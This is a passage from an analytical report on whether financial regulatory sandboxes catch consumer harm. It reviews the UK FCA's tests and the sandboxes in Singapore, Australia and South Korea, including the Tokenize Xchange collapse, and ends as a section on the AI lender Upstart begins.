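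Firms may also behave differently when a regulator is watching. During the test, the start-up's founder might phone every customer whose rent is late, knowing that a case officer will read the results. With 200,000 customers, a call centre or a chatbot would handle late rent instead. The test results would therefore partly reflect the founder's personal attention, which later customers would not get.

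In a small test, staff can give participants help that would be hard to provide at scale. This happened in the pilot of M-PESA, the mobile money service on which M-Shwari was later built. Hughes and Lonie recount in *M-PESA* (2007) that shop assistants hesitated to hand over cash on the basis of a text message, so Lonie visited the agents every day to help with withdrawals until they got used to them. Daily visits were sensible with eight shops, but M-PESA eventually had more than 80,000 agents. It is hard to say how much such help distorts sandbox results, because that would require measuring the same firm's conduct before and after it leaves the sandbox.

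Fraud also depends on scale. Suppose a gang must spend £20,000 to work out how to trick the bill-paying app, and can then steal £100 from one customer in ten. It would lose money if the app had 500 customers, because it would collect only £5,000, but it would collect £2 million if the app had 200,000. The gang therefore has no reason to exploit the weakness during a small test, even though the weakness is already there.

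Evidence from Kenya is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Ngugi, in *Booming digital credit triggers fresh push for fraud control*, reports that digital lenders are strengthening their identity checks and fraud detection as mobile credit grows. In FSD Kenya's 2024 figures, 9.8% of mobile money users had lost money from their accounts, though some of those losses may have been due to mistakes rather than fraud. A firm can partly make up for the absence of criminals in a small test by paying security testers to attack the product.

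### What small tests find well

Small tests are good at finding faults that are common, appear quickly and are easy to see. The M-PESA pilot, which began in October 2005, had nearly 500 customers, and they soon began losing their M-PESA SIM cards. About half already owned a phone, so they kept the M-PESA card in a wallet and swapped it in when they needed it. After replacing about a dozen cards, the team moved customers' accounts to their own phone numbers, and losses became negligible. A dozen cases among 500 people is a rate of about 2.4%, and a test of that size is almost certain to reveal a problem that common.

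The pilot also revealed problems that the team had not expected. Customers used the service to repay microfinance loans, which they had previously repaid in cash at weekly group meetings. Once they could pay by phone, attendance fell, which dismayed the lender, Faulu Kenya. MicroSave's *Briefing Note #159* adds that the new system increased the record-keeping for the groups' officers, which people had expected it to reduce. The team found these problems even though Faulu had picked the groups most likely to cope with a mobile phone and left others for later.

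How a firm looks for faults can matter as much as how many customers it has. Suppose a robo-adviser gives unsuitable advice to 1% of its 500 test customers, and one in ten of those affected complains. The firm has a 61% chance of receiving no complaints, the same as for a harm one-tenth as common that every affected customer reports. If a qualified adviser instead reads every recommendation and recognises 90% of the unsuitable ones, the chance of missing them all is about 1%. The adviser can also spot bad advice the day the software gives it, perhaps years before the customer loses money.

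*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against using voluntary reports, which resemble complaints, to estimate how often a side effect occurs. Complaints can also under-represent the customers most at risk. In Kenya, some borrowers who needed customer care could not work out how to contact it. Borrowers with only primary schooling were almost twice as likely as better-educated borrowers to have trouble understanding their loan terms or reaching customer care.

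Expert review can catch a fault only if the expert can see it in what the product does. Nobody reading an M-Shwari loan offer could have known that the borrower would skip meals to repay it. Finding that out requires asking customers, ideally some months after the test has ended. In Tanzania, CGAP found that phone surveys were affordable and that their results closely matched lenders' own data.

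## What the UK tests found

The FCA's October 2017 report on the sandbox's first year is still the fullest evidence on whether the UK's live tests caught harms. It covers money transfers, automated advice, insurance, savings apps and a guaranteed house sale. Later FCA publications contain more about the firms than about their customers.

### How many firms tested

By October 2017, 146 firms had applied to join the first two cohorts. The FCA had accepted 50 of them, and 41 had tested or were testing. The other nine could not test, in some cases because they failed to secure a partner they needed. In the first cohort, 75% of accepted firms had completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested had significantly changed their business model ahead of that launch.

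These percentages describe very few firms. The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 applicants for the first cohort (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*), so about 18 firms had finished. Of these, 16 were heading for a launch and six had changed their model.

Those six changes are the closest the first-year figures come to evidence that firms corrected harms before scaling up. But the FCA does not explain what the firms changed or why. It reports the figure while discussing whether customers wanted the products and whether the technology worked. A firm that finds its app too expensive to sell may change its business model even if it has harmed no one. The figure could also miss smaller fixes, as the World Bank's survey could.

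The FCA has since accepted a much smaller share of applicants. Its figures for 2025 are in *Innovation Insights*, published in April 2026, and those for 2025/26 are on a performance metrics page, *Theme 4*.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts | 146 | 50 | 34% |
| Launch to end of 2023 | 629 | 172 | 27% |
| 2025 | about 95 | about 12 | 13% |
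| 2025/26 | 142 | about 14 | 10% |

(The periods overlap, and the approximate numbers follow from the FCA's percentages.)

Accepted firms do not always go on to test. *10 Year Anniversary*, the FCA's review of its innovation services, gives the share that did in several sectors, from 25% in fund tokenisation, where investors hold shares in a fund as digital tokens, to 67% in financial inclusion. In retail lending, the FCA accepted 35 firms and 36% of them tested, or about 13 in more than seven years. That is not many, given that Kenya's experience suggests live tests in lending could reveal a lot about harm.

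### What the FCA kept out

The FCA mostly declined applications for reasons other than danger, so its 10% acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that it was turning away many dangerous products. In 2025/26, the most common reasons it gave for declining applications to the sandbox and its related advice service were that the firm did not need support (59%) and that the product was not genuinely innovative (58%). Applications to the sandbox also rose from 52 to 142 in a year, while the FCA supported about as many firms as before.

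The FCA often rejects sandbox proposals for "buy now, pay later" and peer-to-peer lending if the benefit to the intended customers is unclear. It also rejects proposals for tokenised assets that lack a suitable test plan. A product refused entry to the sandbox may still reach the market. The FCA suggests that firms with conventional products may be better off applying for ordinary authorisation.

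The conditions for authorisation excluded some risky activities from the early tests. Several firms wanted to underwrite insurance, which would have made them responsible for paying claims. Many could not meet the FCA's requirements for insurers, and their alternative was to sell policies underwritten by an established company. Firms that hoped to run trading venues had similar trouble. This screening protected test customers from start-ups that might not have been able to pay, but it also meant the tests could not show how a start-up insurer would cope with a bad year.

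In other cases the firm changed its product before the test. Laka sold bicycle insurance and charged customers at the end of each month according to the cost of that month's claims. If 100 cyclists belonged to the scheme and thieves took ten bicycles worth £1,000 each, every member would owe £100, before any fee to the firm. If thieves took 40 bicycles, each member would owe £400. According to *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA's evaluation of the department that runs the sandbox, Laka introduced a cap on the monthly premium while working with the FCA on safeguards for the test. The cap dealt with a real danger, but somebody spotted that danger in the design, without waiting for a customer to receive a large bill.

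Fahy interviewed 15 sandbox firms and six others for a doctoral dissertation, and reports the results in a chapter titled *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022). The interviews suggest that firms discussed regulatory questions with the FCA almost entirely before the live test, while they were applying, seeking authorisation and negotiating the test plan. Several firms simplified their products after learning that the original versions would trigger complicated rules. More than half of the people interviewed said the test was less about whether the technology worked than about establishing that they could offer the product legally.

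Fahy's account is good evidence of screening, but simplifying a product does not always make it safer. A firm may drop a harmless feature because it would require an expensive licence. Fahy was also studying how the sandbox helped innovation, and spoke only to small and medium-sized companies, whose customers might have described the tests differently.

### Sending money through a digital currency

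Several first-year firms used digital currencies to send money abroad. They took a customer's pounds, bought a digital currency, sold it for the recipient's currency and paid out the proceeds. One firm tested this between Britain and South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the fastest took about two minutes. At its best rates, the firm was between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

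The money might disappear on the way, so in many of these tests the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund if it did. This form of containment dealt with the worst outcome for a customer, but it may not have covered smaller losses. If a customer sends £200 and the digital currency falls by 3% before the firm sells it, either the firm or the customer must bear a £6 loss. The FCA does not explain who bore such losses in the tests.

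The FCA did learn something from watching the transfers. It lists five factors that limited the success of the tests:

- uncertainty about how long a transaction would take
- changes in the value of the digital currency
- the need for enough liquidity to convert the money
- transaction fees
- the availability of exchanges

These observations are the clearest findings about risk in the first-year report, and they are a modest form of detection. Digital currencies were known to be volatile in 2016, but a firm could not know how much this would matter until it had made real transfers. The FCA says that testing helped firms improve their risk management before a full launch, but it does not describe any particular improvement or say how many transfers arrived late or lost value. Another regulator could learn from the list which problems to measure, but not how serious they were.

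The FCA was more open about a problem that affected the firms. Banks refused accounts to some firms in the first two cohorts, particularly those that used the technology behind digital currencies or wanted to become payment or electronic money institutions. Some could not run their tests as planned. The FCA described what looked like blanket refusals and found that banks applied their own criteria inconsistently. The sandbox gave it a closer view of an obstacle to competition, which was useful but had little to do with whether the products were safe.

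### Checking automated advice

A test of automated debt advice had the most promising design for catching harms. An experienced adviser sat with the client while the software produced its recommendation. The adviser could check and amend the recommendation before the client received it, and the firm could then use the adviser's assessments to correct the algorithm.

With this arrangement, a firm could detect errors and contain the harm at the same time. If the software told someone to pay off a credit card before overdue rent, the adviser could protect that client immediately. The firm would also learn about the error without relying on complaints, and could fix it before offering the advice to thousands of people.

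The FCA does not report how many recommendations the adviser amended or what was wrong with them. It says only that amendments to the algorithm "could" follow. If the adviser had changed 30 of the first 100 recommendations and two of the next 100, that would be good evidence that the test caught a harm and the firm corrected it. Changing none would also be informative, provided the adviser reviewed them carefully. The test was a sensible way to look for harm, but without these numbers we can't tell whether it found any.

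Another firm automated the whole process. Customers answered an online questionnaire and immediately received a report recommending investments. The firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable, and a qualified adviser checked the report in the meantime. This safeguard was weaker than having an adviser in the room, because customers could ignore the instruction. The test was still running when the FCA described it in 2017. In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA says that 1825, part of the Standard Life group, tested an end-to-end advice process in the sandbox, but gives no error rate.

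The 2019 evaluation reports some faults in automated advice, but FCA staff found them through ordinary supervision. They examined a sample of recommendations from two firms that had used the FCA's Advice Unit, which gives regulatory feedback to companies developing automated advice. The staff were generally positive and praised the attention the firms paid to vulnerable customers. They also found that the firms needed to improve how they applied the rules on disclosing costs and charges, and how they worded the reports explaining why an investment was suitable. A supervisor can find such faults by reading the advice of any authorised firm. A sandbox might allow a supervisor to find them earlier, when fewer people have received the advice.

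### A guaranteed sale and a savings trial

One first-year firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's market value without interest. If the firm failed to sell five homes worth £300,000 each, it would need £1,425,000 for the loans, and customers might already have committed to buying another home. To contain the potential harm, the FCA made the firm hold more capital than the regulations required.

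The test could also have detected harm. Six months is long enough to see whether the firm kept its promise to everyone who joined in the first three months, which the firm set out to test. But the FCA reports only that demand exceeded expectations and that customers' feedback led to a better-value price. It does not say how many homes sold on time. Even if all of them had, the results would have been little guide to what would happen if house prices fell, when many customers' homes might go unsold at the same time.

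Another firm used its exit plan to close its test early because too few customers had signed up. This is the only early closure the FCA describes in the first-year report, and it is not an example of a regulator stopping a harmful product. It is mildly reassuring about exit plans, though closing a service is much easier when hardly anyone uses it.

The best measurement in the first year was of a benefit. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app that used automatic rules to help customers save. Before the test, they worked with the FCA's behavioural economists to make sure the results would be statistically significant. According to the FCA, customers who used the rules saved about 30% more than in the same month of the previous year, and about 20% more than similar people outside the trial.

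The same comparison could have helped detect harm. Someone who saves too much early in the month may go overdrawn later, so the researchers could have compared overdraft charges as well as savings, but the FCA does not report that they did. Still, the trial shows that a sandbox test can have a proper comparison group when a large bank supplies the customers.

### Recurring payments

A later test came closer to using evidence about customers to protect people more widely. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, funded by the UK's nine largest current account providers, wanted to test variable recurring payments. These let a customer authorise a company once to collect different amounts from a bank account without asking each time. This would be very convenient for the imaginary bill-paying app, but customers may not understand what they have agreed to.

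The organisation used the sandbox to gather evidence on how well consumers understood the payments. The FCA says the testing allowed the organisation to develop consumer protection guidelines specific to these payments. The organisation then developed technical standards, and the UK's competition authority ordered the nine biggest banking groups to adopt the system for moving customers' money between accounts.

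This example has more of the elements of early detection than most of the others. Somebody identified a possible harm, collected evidence from users and wrote protections before the system spread. But the FCA does not say what the users misunderstood, or which guideline changed as a result. The organisation might have written much the same guidelines without the test. It is therefore a plausible but unproven case of detection, and perhaps the best one in the UK record.

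### What the FCA did not publish

The 2017 report does not give the number of customers in any test, the number of complaints or the amount of money customers lost. It does not mention any test that the FCA or a firm stopped because of harm. The FCA states that all the tests kept to its standard safeguards, but a firm can follow every safeguard and still give bad advice.

The FCA may know much more from the firms' final reports. Outsiders can't easily find out, because firms that fail at any stage don't have to explain publicly what went wrong. Fahy points out that other companies and foreign regulators therefore cannot learn from those failures. Some of the firms interviewed wanted the FCA to set up a network where former participants could share what they had learned.

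Fahy also worries that regulators may conclude too much from sandbox tests. The FCA's tests are not scientific experiments, and their customers may not represent the eventual market. Yet the FCA refers to the tests in its policy papers, and several firms said that their tests had informed the FCA's view of a technology. A small test that goes well could make a regulator overconfident about a whole class of products. Fahy does not show that this has happened, but publishing the numbers would make such overconfidence less likely.

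The 2019 evaluation does not fill the gaps. By then 47 firms had completed tests, and another 63 were testing or preparing to. The FCA set out to assess whether its support gave firms more certainty about regulation, put pressure on established companies to improve, and encouraged innovation in Britain and abroad. None of these questions requires counting harmed customers. The FCA acknowledged that most of the firms still had few customers, and that it lacked the evidence to claim that its support made firms treat customers more fairly.

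In the evaluation, the FCA says it "may monitor complaints volumes" in future, along with breaches of its conduct rules, problems with advertising and firm failures. This was a good list, but it came almost three years after the sandbox opened. *10 Year Anniversary* follows up individual firms under the heading "Where are they now?", and most of the entries describe growth, investment or awards. For example, the FCA reports that Laka now operates without restrictions and on a larger scale, but not whether any customer has disputed a premium.

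### What happened to the firms

A stricter test of the sandbox would check whether firms harmed customers after leaving it, but the FCA's own follow-up looked at whether they survived. About two years after testing, 76% of the firms in the first cohort were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had turned down. Because the FCA chose which applicants to accept, the gap does not show that the sandbox helped firms survive.

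In 2021, an independent count by the news site AltFi found that 22% of participants had gone out of business (Chatenay, 2021, *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*). That would be about 24 of the 108 entries in the first six cohorts. The failures included nine of the 24 firms in the second cohort and five of the 29 in the fourth.

Chatenay compares the 22% with a figure of 60% for all new British businesses in their first three years. This comparison makes the sandbox look better than it should, because its participants included long-established banks, and firms in the most recent cohorts had entered less than three years earlier. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* reports that 60% of the firms that completed testing had made "positive progress", but any one of new funding, a partnership, a product launch or industry recognition, such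 as an award, could count as progress.

A closure is also poor evidence of harm, because a savings app that runs out of investors may still return all its customers' money. To find out which graduates did harm customers, someone would have to check each sandbox firm against the FCA's register, insolvency notices, ombudsman decisions and enforcement records. Nobody appears to have published such a check or any other systematic evidence of how many graduates lost customers' money or faced enforcement action, so the number could be zero or considerably higher.

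A natural time to start collecting this evidence would be when firms leave the sandbox. In a survey described in Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), participants wanted more clarity about when they had left. Chatenay reports that by 2021 the FCA was planning a "regulatory nursery" to oversee fintech firms just after authorisation. Closer supervision at that stage could find problems that a six-month test had missed. It would also show how well the sandbox worked if the FCA recorded which problems had already been present during the test.

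### Testing since 2025

Firms still bring automated advice products to the sandbox. Count Finance developed an app that recommends savings and investments without a human adviser, and tested the advice for accuracy, reliability and compliance in the live market. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the test focused on the algorithm's performance and the firm's internal controls and reporting, and allowed the FCA to explore the risks and safeguards of automated advice.

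Accuracy is the right thing to measure, but the FCA does not report how accurate the advice was, how the firm defined an error or who checked. It gave more detail about the debt-advice test nine years earlier. Its account of Bourn AI, which uses generative AI and other methods to assess small businesses for credit, is similarly brief. The test covered credit assessment, operations and compliance. It gave the FCA "insights" into responsible use of the technology, but the FCA does not say what they were.

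The larger change is in how the FCA groups its tests. Firms in the early cohorts had little in common except their entry date, so a bicycle insurer could be in the same cohort as a bank. The FCA has now formed a cohort of firms that plan to issue UK stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency such as the pound. In November 2026, the FCA said these firms were testing how its proposed requirements could work in practice, and that the evidence would support its policy work.

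On 30 June 2026, PYMNTS's *UK Reduces Capital Requirements for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) reported that Britain had introduced new rules for digital assets. The FCA's descriptions of the cohort explain its purpose but not its results, so it is unclear whether the tests influenced those rules. If they did, it would help to know whether they revealed a danger to customers or only showed that a requirement was expensive for issuers.

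The FCA plans to use more cohorts of this kind in 2026–27 and to say more clearly what it wants to see in testing. It hopes that cohorts will produce comparable evidence on how policy proposals work in practice. They could also produce comparable evidence on harm. Suppose eight issuers each test with 500 customers and record every time a customer asks to exchange tokens for pounds and does not receive the money within a day. If none of the 4,000 customers has this problem, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its frequency at 0.075%, compared with 0.6% for a single firm.

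The lower bound would apply to the group only if the issuers used the same definition and ran similar risks. If one issuer had a weakness that the others did not share, it could show up only among that issuer's 500 customers.

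## Who gets in, and where losses occurred: Singapore, Australia and South Korea

A sandbox can have a good record because its tests catch harms or because it admits only firms that were unlikely to cause any. Suppose 100 firms apply for 20 places, and 20 of the applicants would harm their customers. A regulator that chose at random would admit about four of the harmful firms, while one that screened applications carefully might admit only one. The second regulator would then have the better record, even if neither learned anything from its live tests.

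This is a selection effect, in which the firms inside a scheme differ from those outside because of how the regulator chose them or which firms applied. It can also make a scheme look worse than it is. A regulator that seeks out unusual and risky products may see more harm than a cautious one, even if its tests are better at finding problems. So to judge a scheme, we need some idea of which firms stayed outside and what happened to their customers. Singapore is a useful case because its sandbox admits very few firms, and a platform outside it collapsed owing customers hundreds of millions of dollars.

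### Which rules Singapore relaxes

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and financial regulator. It decides case by case which rules to relax for a sandbox firm, but it keeps some in force throughout the test. These are the main examples in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016):

| Rules MAS may relax | Rules MAS keeps |
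|---|---|
| Minimum capital and liquid assets | Handling of customers' money and assets |
| Track record, reputation and size | Honesty and integrity of the people involved |
| Board composition and management experience | Confidentiality of customer information |
| Guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing | Controls on money laundering and terrorist financing |

Most of the rules that MAS may relax concern whether a firm is strong and experienced enough to survive. A weak firm can fail without costing its customers anything, provided it keeps their money separate from its own. Suppose a payments start-up holds S$1 million (Singapore dollars) for customers in a separate account and has S$100,000 of its own. If it spends the S$100,000 and closes, the customers' money should still be there, but it may be gone if the firm has been paying its staff out of the customers' account.

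Relaxing the other rules can still expose customers to harm. A firm with looser technology controls is more likely to send a payment to the wrong person, and a firm with little capital is less able to cover the loss. MAS therefore expects limits on the test, such as a cap on customers or transactions. Applicants must estimate the largest loss their proposal could cause, including any knock-on effects.

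Firms must also tell customers that the service is in a sandbox and get them to acknowledge the risks, which the FCA requires only in some tests. An applicant should already have tested the product in a laboratory and identified the risks found there, so some faults should be removed before any customer uses it.

Under the guidelines, a firm can ask for more time if a live test reveals a serious flaw that it needs to fix. MAS will end the test if the risks from the flaw outweigh the product's benefits and the firm acknowledges that it can't fix the flaw in time. MAS can also end a test for other reasons, such as a breach of its conditions. The number of tests MAS had stopped or extended because of a flaw would be direct evidence that testing catches flaws, but MAS did not include this number when it summarised the scheme for parliament in 2025.

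### Nineteen firms in nine years

The Monetary Authority of Singapore had accepted 19 firms into its sandbox since 2016, according to its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Statistics* (2025), which answered a question asked that October. Fifteen of the firms had graduated and obtained licences, and one of those 15 had since ceased operations.

Neither the question nor the answer covered complaints or losses. The answer also left out what had happened to the four firms that had not graduated, some of which may still have been testing. *Regulating FinTech* (Lin, 2019) reports that one early participant, TransferFriend, left the sandbox without obtaining the regulatory status it needed.

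Lin, a law professor in Singapore who interviewed MAS officials, also describes how few applicants got that far. Of more than 50 formal applications, firms withdrew about half, and in about a third of cases they went ahead without needing the sandbox. MAS had approved or was still reviewing the rest, which would be about eight if there were exactly 50 applications.

MAS regarded the sandbox as a last resort for cases where it was unclear how existing rules applied. Financial institutions in Singapore can launch a new service without asking permission if they have done their due diligence and break no rules. Many new products reach customers this way, so the sandbox's record covers only a small and unusual part of the market.

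A later attempt to widen entry did not change this. In January 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) introduced Sandbox Plus, which was open to early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it. First movers could also apply for a grant. By October 2025, MAS had approved no applications, because most relied on technologies that already existed in Singapore. This explanation is puzzling, since early adopters by definition use something another firm has already introduced, but perhaps the applicants had adopted the technologies too late to qualify.

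Nineteen firms are too few to establish a low rate of harm. Even if MAS had looked carefully and found that none of them had seriously harmed customers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 15%, or roughly one firm in seven. That bound would apply only to the kind of firm that MAS accepts. Without following up the firms that withdrew, nobody can tell whether they included the most dangerous ones or simply found the process too slow.

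The graduation rate of 79% has the same weakness. MAS expects applicants to intend and be able to offer their product more widely in Singapore after the test, and it then grants a licence only to those that meet the full requirements. The tests may have helped firms to improve, but MAS may also have picked firms that would have obtained licences anyway.

### The IMF wanted more checking

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which assesses countries' financial systems, sent staff to Singapore in November 2018. The IMF's *Singapore Technical Note* (2019) suggests that selection did not always favour safe firms. Sandbox firms tended to have less money, less experienced managers and less practice at managing risk than ordinary licence applicants. Fintech specialists at MAS assessed applicants mainly on innovation, and supervisors helped set the safeguards. The full licensing assessment came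 at the end.

This order makes sense if the point is to give unfinished firms a chance. It also means MAS cannot rely on entry screening to make the test safe, so it matters how closely the regulator watches firms once they have customers.

Firms had to report regularly on their technology, business targets and compliance. MAS discussed money-laundering controls with them between once a month and once a quarter, depending on how well each firm understood the rules. In at least one case, it required applicants to take training before entering. A firm that failed to apply the controls properly could lose its place in the sandbox.

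The IMF nevertheless recommended that MAS put more emphasis on verifying compliance. A start-up might report each month that it holds S$1 million of customers' money in a separate account. To verify this, a supervisor could ask the bank for the balance and compare it with the start-up's record of what it owes each customer. If the bank reports S$700,000, the supervisor has found a shortfall that the monthly reports did not show.

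The IMF's other principles for supervising sandbox firms include:

- putting graduates through the same licensing process as any other firm
- telling customers what being in a sandbox means for them
- giving technical specialists and ordinary supervisors clear, coordinated roles
- assessing technology and cyber risks closely
- continuing supervision after licensing, both on site and from a distance

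These principles are sensible, but they offer little independent support for the Singapore scheme because the IMF developed them with MAS's help and based them largely on MAS's approach. The IMF credited the sandbox with giving firms more certainty, teaching supervisors about technology and helping MAS identify rules that might need review. It gave no example of a test that revealed harm to customers. Its main concern was that a failure could damage MAS's reputation, and it gave MAS three to five years to strengthen verification.

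At the time, MAS was also planning a faster track called Sandbox Express, with standard conditions for low-risk firms in insurance broking, money transfers and market operation. Firms would report every two months, and some might face no on-site supervision during the test. This would save time but leave MAS more dependent on what the firms chose to report.

The IMF saw cryptocurrency exchanges, which it discussed separately from the sandbox, as a more urgent concern. Singapore had just passed the Payment Services Act 2019, which would require many exchanges to obtain a licence. The IMF warned that the Act gave MAS weaker powers to protect investors on exchanges for payment tokens such as Bitcoin than on exchanges for digital securities. It recommended that MAS prepare its departments within a year to supervise the growing sector.

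### Tokenize Xchange

One of the exchanges affected was Tokenize Xchange, operated by AmazingTech. When the Act came into force in January 2020, some firms were already providing services that now needed a licence. Linklaters, a law firm, explains that these firms received a temporary exemption to avoid disruption while MAS assessed their applications. This allowed Tokenize, which was never in the sandbox, to serve customers for more than five years without a licence.

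Tokenize appeared to be doing well. Fintech News Singapore reports that the company was founded in 2017, won full approval for an exchange in Malaysia in 2020 and raised another US$11.5 million in 2023. MAS rejected its Singapore application on 4 July 2025, which ended the exemption. Four days later, Tokenize told users by email that its licensing discussions with Singapore regulators were in their final stages.

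After the rejection, Tokenize had to wind down its payment services and return customers' money and digital tokens. In mid-July, customers complained to MAS about delayed withdrawals. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Investigation Into Tokenize Xchange Operated By Amazingtech Pte Ltd* (2025), MAS then found signs that the company could not repay everyone and might not have kept customers' assets separate. MAS also found signs that the company had misled it about this in its licence application. On 31 July, prosecutors charged its founder with fraudulent trading.

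The High Court put the company under interim managers in August. They estimated that it owed customers S$266.3 million, and 2,241 customers had registered with them by 9 September, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On The Ceasing Of Operations* (2025). MAS could not give parliament its own figures for the customers and money affected because it did not regulate the company. The managers expected to raise only S$2.6 million from the company's assets, about one cent for every dollar owed, according to *Tokenize Xchange users sue founder and his wife for over $60m* (Goh, 2025).

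Former customers of Tokenize Xchange are suing its founder and his former wife, who was its chief operating officer, alleging that they misappropriated customers' money. *Assets of Tokenize Xchange founder and his ex-wife frozen by court order* (Tay, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a court had kept in place a freeze on up to almost S$53 million of their assets. The founder denies having been the sole decision-maker or driving force behind the company. The freeze preserves assets for a possible award and does not establish that either of them took customers' money.

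The case shows the danger of letting a firm grow before deciding whether it is fit to operate. MAS refused the licence only after customers had entrusted the company with hundreds of millions of dollars. It gave notice that it intended to refuse the licence on 26 November 2024, according to *Tokenize Exchange Interim Judicial Managers Update* (Tan, 2025), a customer's summary of court documents. Giving the company a chance to respond was fair, but another seven months passed before the final decision.

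A sandbox limit would probably have reduced the loss. If Tokenize had been allowed to hold no more than S$5 million for customers until MAS decided, and had obeyed that limit, the shortfall could not have exceeded that amount. But the exemption was for firms that already had customers. A low limit might have forced some of them to send customers away, causing the disruption the exemption was meant to prevent. A limit on new deposits could have been a reasonable compromise.

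A sandbox might not have found the shortfall. MAS might well have refused Tokenize entry, since several other cryptocurrency exchanges already operated in Singapore. If Tokenize had entered, the rules on customers' assets would still have applied, but MAS might have relied on the company's own reports of its compliance. If the company was willing to mislead MAS in a licence application, it could have done so in those reports too.

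Customers were also unlikely to notice a shortfall. Suppose an exchange owes customers S$100 million but holds only S$40 million. If customers withdraw S$2 million a month and deposit the same amount, the exchange can pay everyone who asks. The shortfall becomes visible when too many customers try to withdraw at once. According to the official account, MAS found signs of the problem at Tokenize only after the wind-down had begun and withdrawals were running late.

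A six-month test with a few hundred satisfied customers could therefore have missed the problem or ended before it arose. The best chance of finding it would have been the kind of verification the IMF recommended for sandbox firms, covering digital wallets as well as bank accounts, on dates the company did not choose. Such checks would work equally well at a firm that had never been in a sandbox.

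The sandbox's figures rightly exclude the loss, because Tokenize was not a participant. But anyone who judged Singapore's approach to new financial firms by its 19 sandbox participants would miss it.

### Australia offered an exemption and few firms used it

Entry in Australia depends less on the regulator's choice. The Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox, introduced in 2020, lets an eligible firm test without holding a financial services or credit licence or negotiating a restricted one. The firm notifies the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), and if ASIC has not responded within 30 days, the exemption begins on the 31st day, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies.

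The firm must still show that its product is innovative and likely to bring a net public benefit, but the limits on testing are standard rather than individually negotiated. ASIC allows tests of up to 24 months and caps total exposure across all customers at A$5 million. For certain services, it also caps each retail client's exposure at A$10,000. Firms must have compensation arrangements, such as professional indemnity insurance, and belong to the national complaints authority (ASIC, 2020).

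An earlier version, which opened in 2016, limited tests to 12 months and 100 retail clients, according to Banking Day's *ASIC gets a bigger sandbox*. Removing the limit on clients while keeping the limit on money could make tests more informative. An investment app whose customers each put in A$10,000 reaches the A$5 million ceiling with 500 customers. At A$500 each, it can have 10,000, enough to reveal much rarer problems for the same total exposure.

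Only 19 firms had participated by December 2025, and four of them were still in the sandbox, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One had obtained a full financial services licence. Three had become authorised representatives, which operate under another firm's licence, but those arrangements had since ended.

Singapore had also accepted 19 firms, and 15 of them had obtained licences. MAS chose firms that seemed able to expand and dealt with them individually, whereas an Australian firm could use the exemption to find out whether it had a viable business. Some Australian firms may have discovered that nobody wanted their product, so the number of licences in Singapore does not show that its tests were better.

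The Australian limits tightly capped potential losses. If all 19 firms had reached the ceiling and lost everything, losses would have totalled A$95 million, far less than Tokenize alone owed its customers. But the limits may also have kept firms away. The government commissioned an independent review, as the law required, and published it in mid-2026 as the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox*. Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC’s regulatory sandbox*, a law firm's summary, reports that the review found the exposure limits and the list of eligible products too restrictive for some firms, the scheme's objectives unclear, and its links to ASIC's main work weak.

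Insurance News' *Overhaul aims to fill underused sandbox* describes the review as "scathing", chiefly because the scheme had attracted so few firms and had no clear purpose. These criticisms concern how well the scheme promoted innovation, not whether any of the 19 firms harmed a customer. Complaints to the national authority could show whether any did, since every participant had to be a member.

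In September 2026, the government decided to repeal the legislation behind the scheme and replace it with a more flexible model, according to Financial Standard. The Australian Treasury's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) also supports themed sandboxes, such as one for digital systems in financial markets, if ASIC has the resources. Grouping similar firms could produce more comparable evidence, as the FCA hopes with stablecoins. But if the new model attracts more firms by raising exposure limits, ASIC will need better checks during tests, because a fault could cost customers more before anyone finds it.

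The regulations allow ASIC to end an individual firm's exemption (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). How often it did so, and why, would be better evidence of how well harms were detected than the repeal of the whole scheme is.

### South Korea approved many more services

South Korea's scheme is larger. Under its Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, in force since April 2019, the Financial Services Commission can exempt a designated service from specified rules for up to two years and then extend the exemption. It designated more than 100 services in roughly the first year. That count is not directly comparable with Singapore's 19 firms, because one company can have several designated services and many participants are established companies. One of the first services designated was KB Kookmin Bank's budget mobile phone service.

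Admitting so many services reduces the small-sample problem, but the results still depend on which firms get in. A large bank can refund customers after a mistake that would bankrupt a start-up, so a low number of unrefunded losses might reflect the banks' wealth more than the quality of the tests.

The Act's compensation rules are unusually favourable to customers. A provider must compensate them for losses its service causes unless it can prove that it was neither negligent nor acting deliberately, so a customer whose payment goes missing does not have to show what the provider did wrong. The provider must also have liability insurance or agree another way to pay claims.

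These rules mainly contain harm, but they could also help detect it. A Korean customer who expects compensation has a much better reason to report a bad result than a client in Utah's legal sandbox had. Compensation claims could therefore be a useful measure of harm if the commission published them alongside the number of customers each service had, and recorded which claims led it to change or revoke a designation.

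## A supervised AI lender in the United States

British and Singaporean regulators published little about what happened in individual tests. Much more is documented about Upstart, an American company whose software is used to decide who can have a loan and at what price. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, supervised Upstart's use of artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2022. A consumer group tested the software from outside in 2020, and a law firm then spent more than three years examining the model itself. Their findings seem to conflict, mostly because they compared different things.

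### How the model decides

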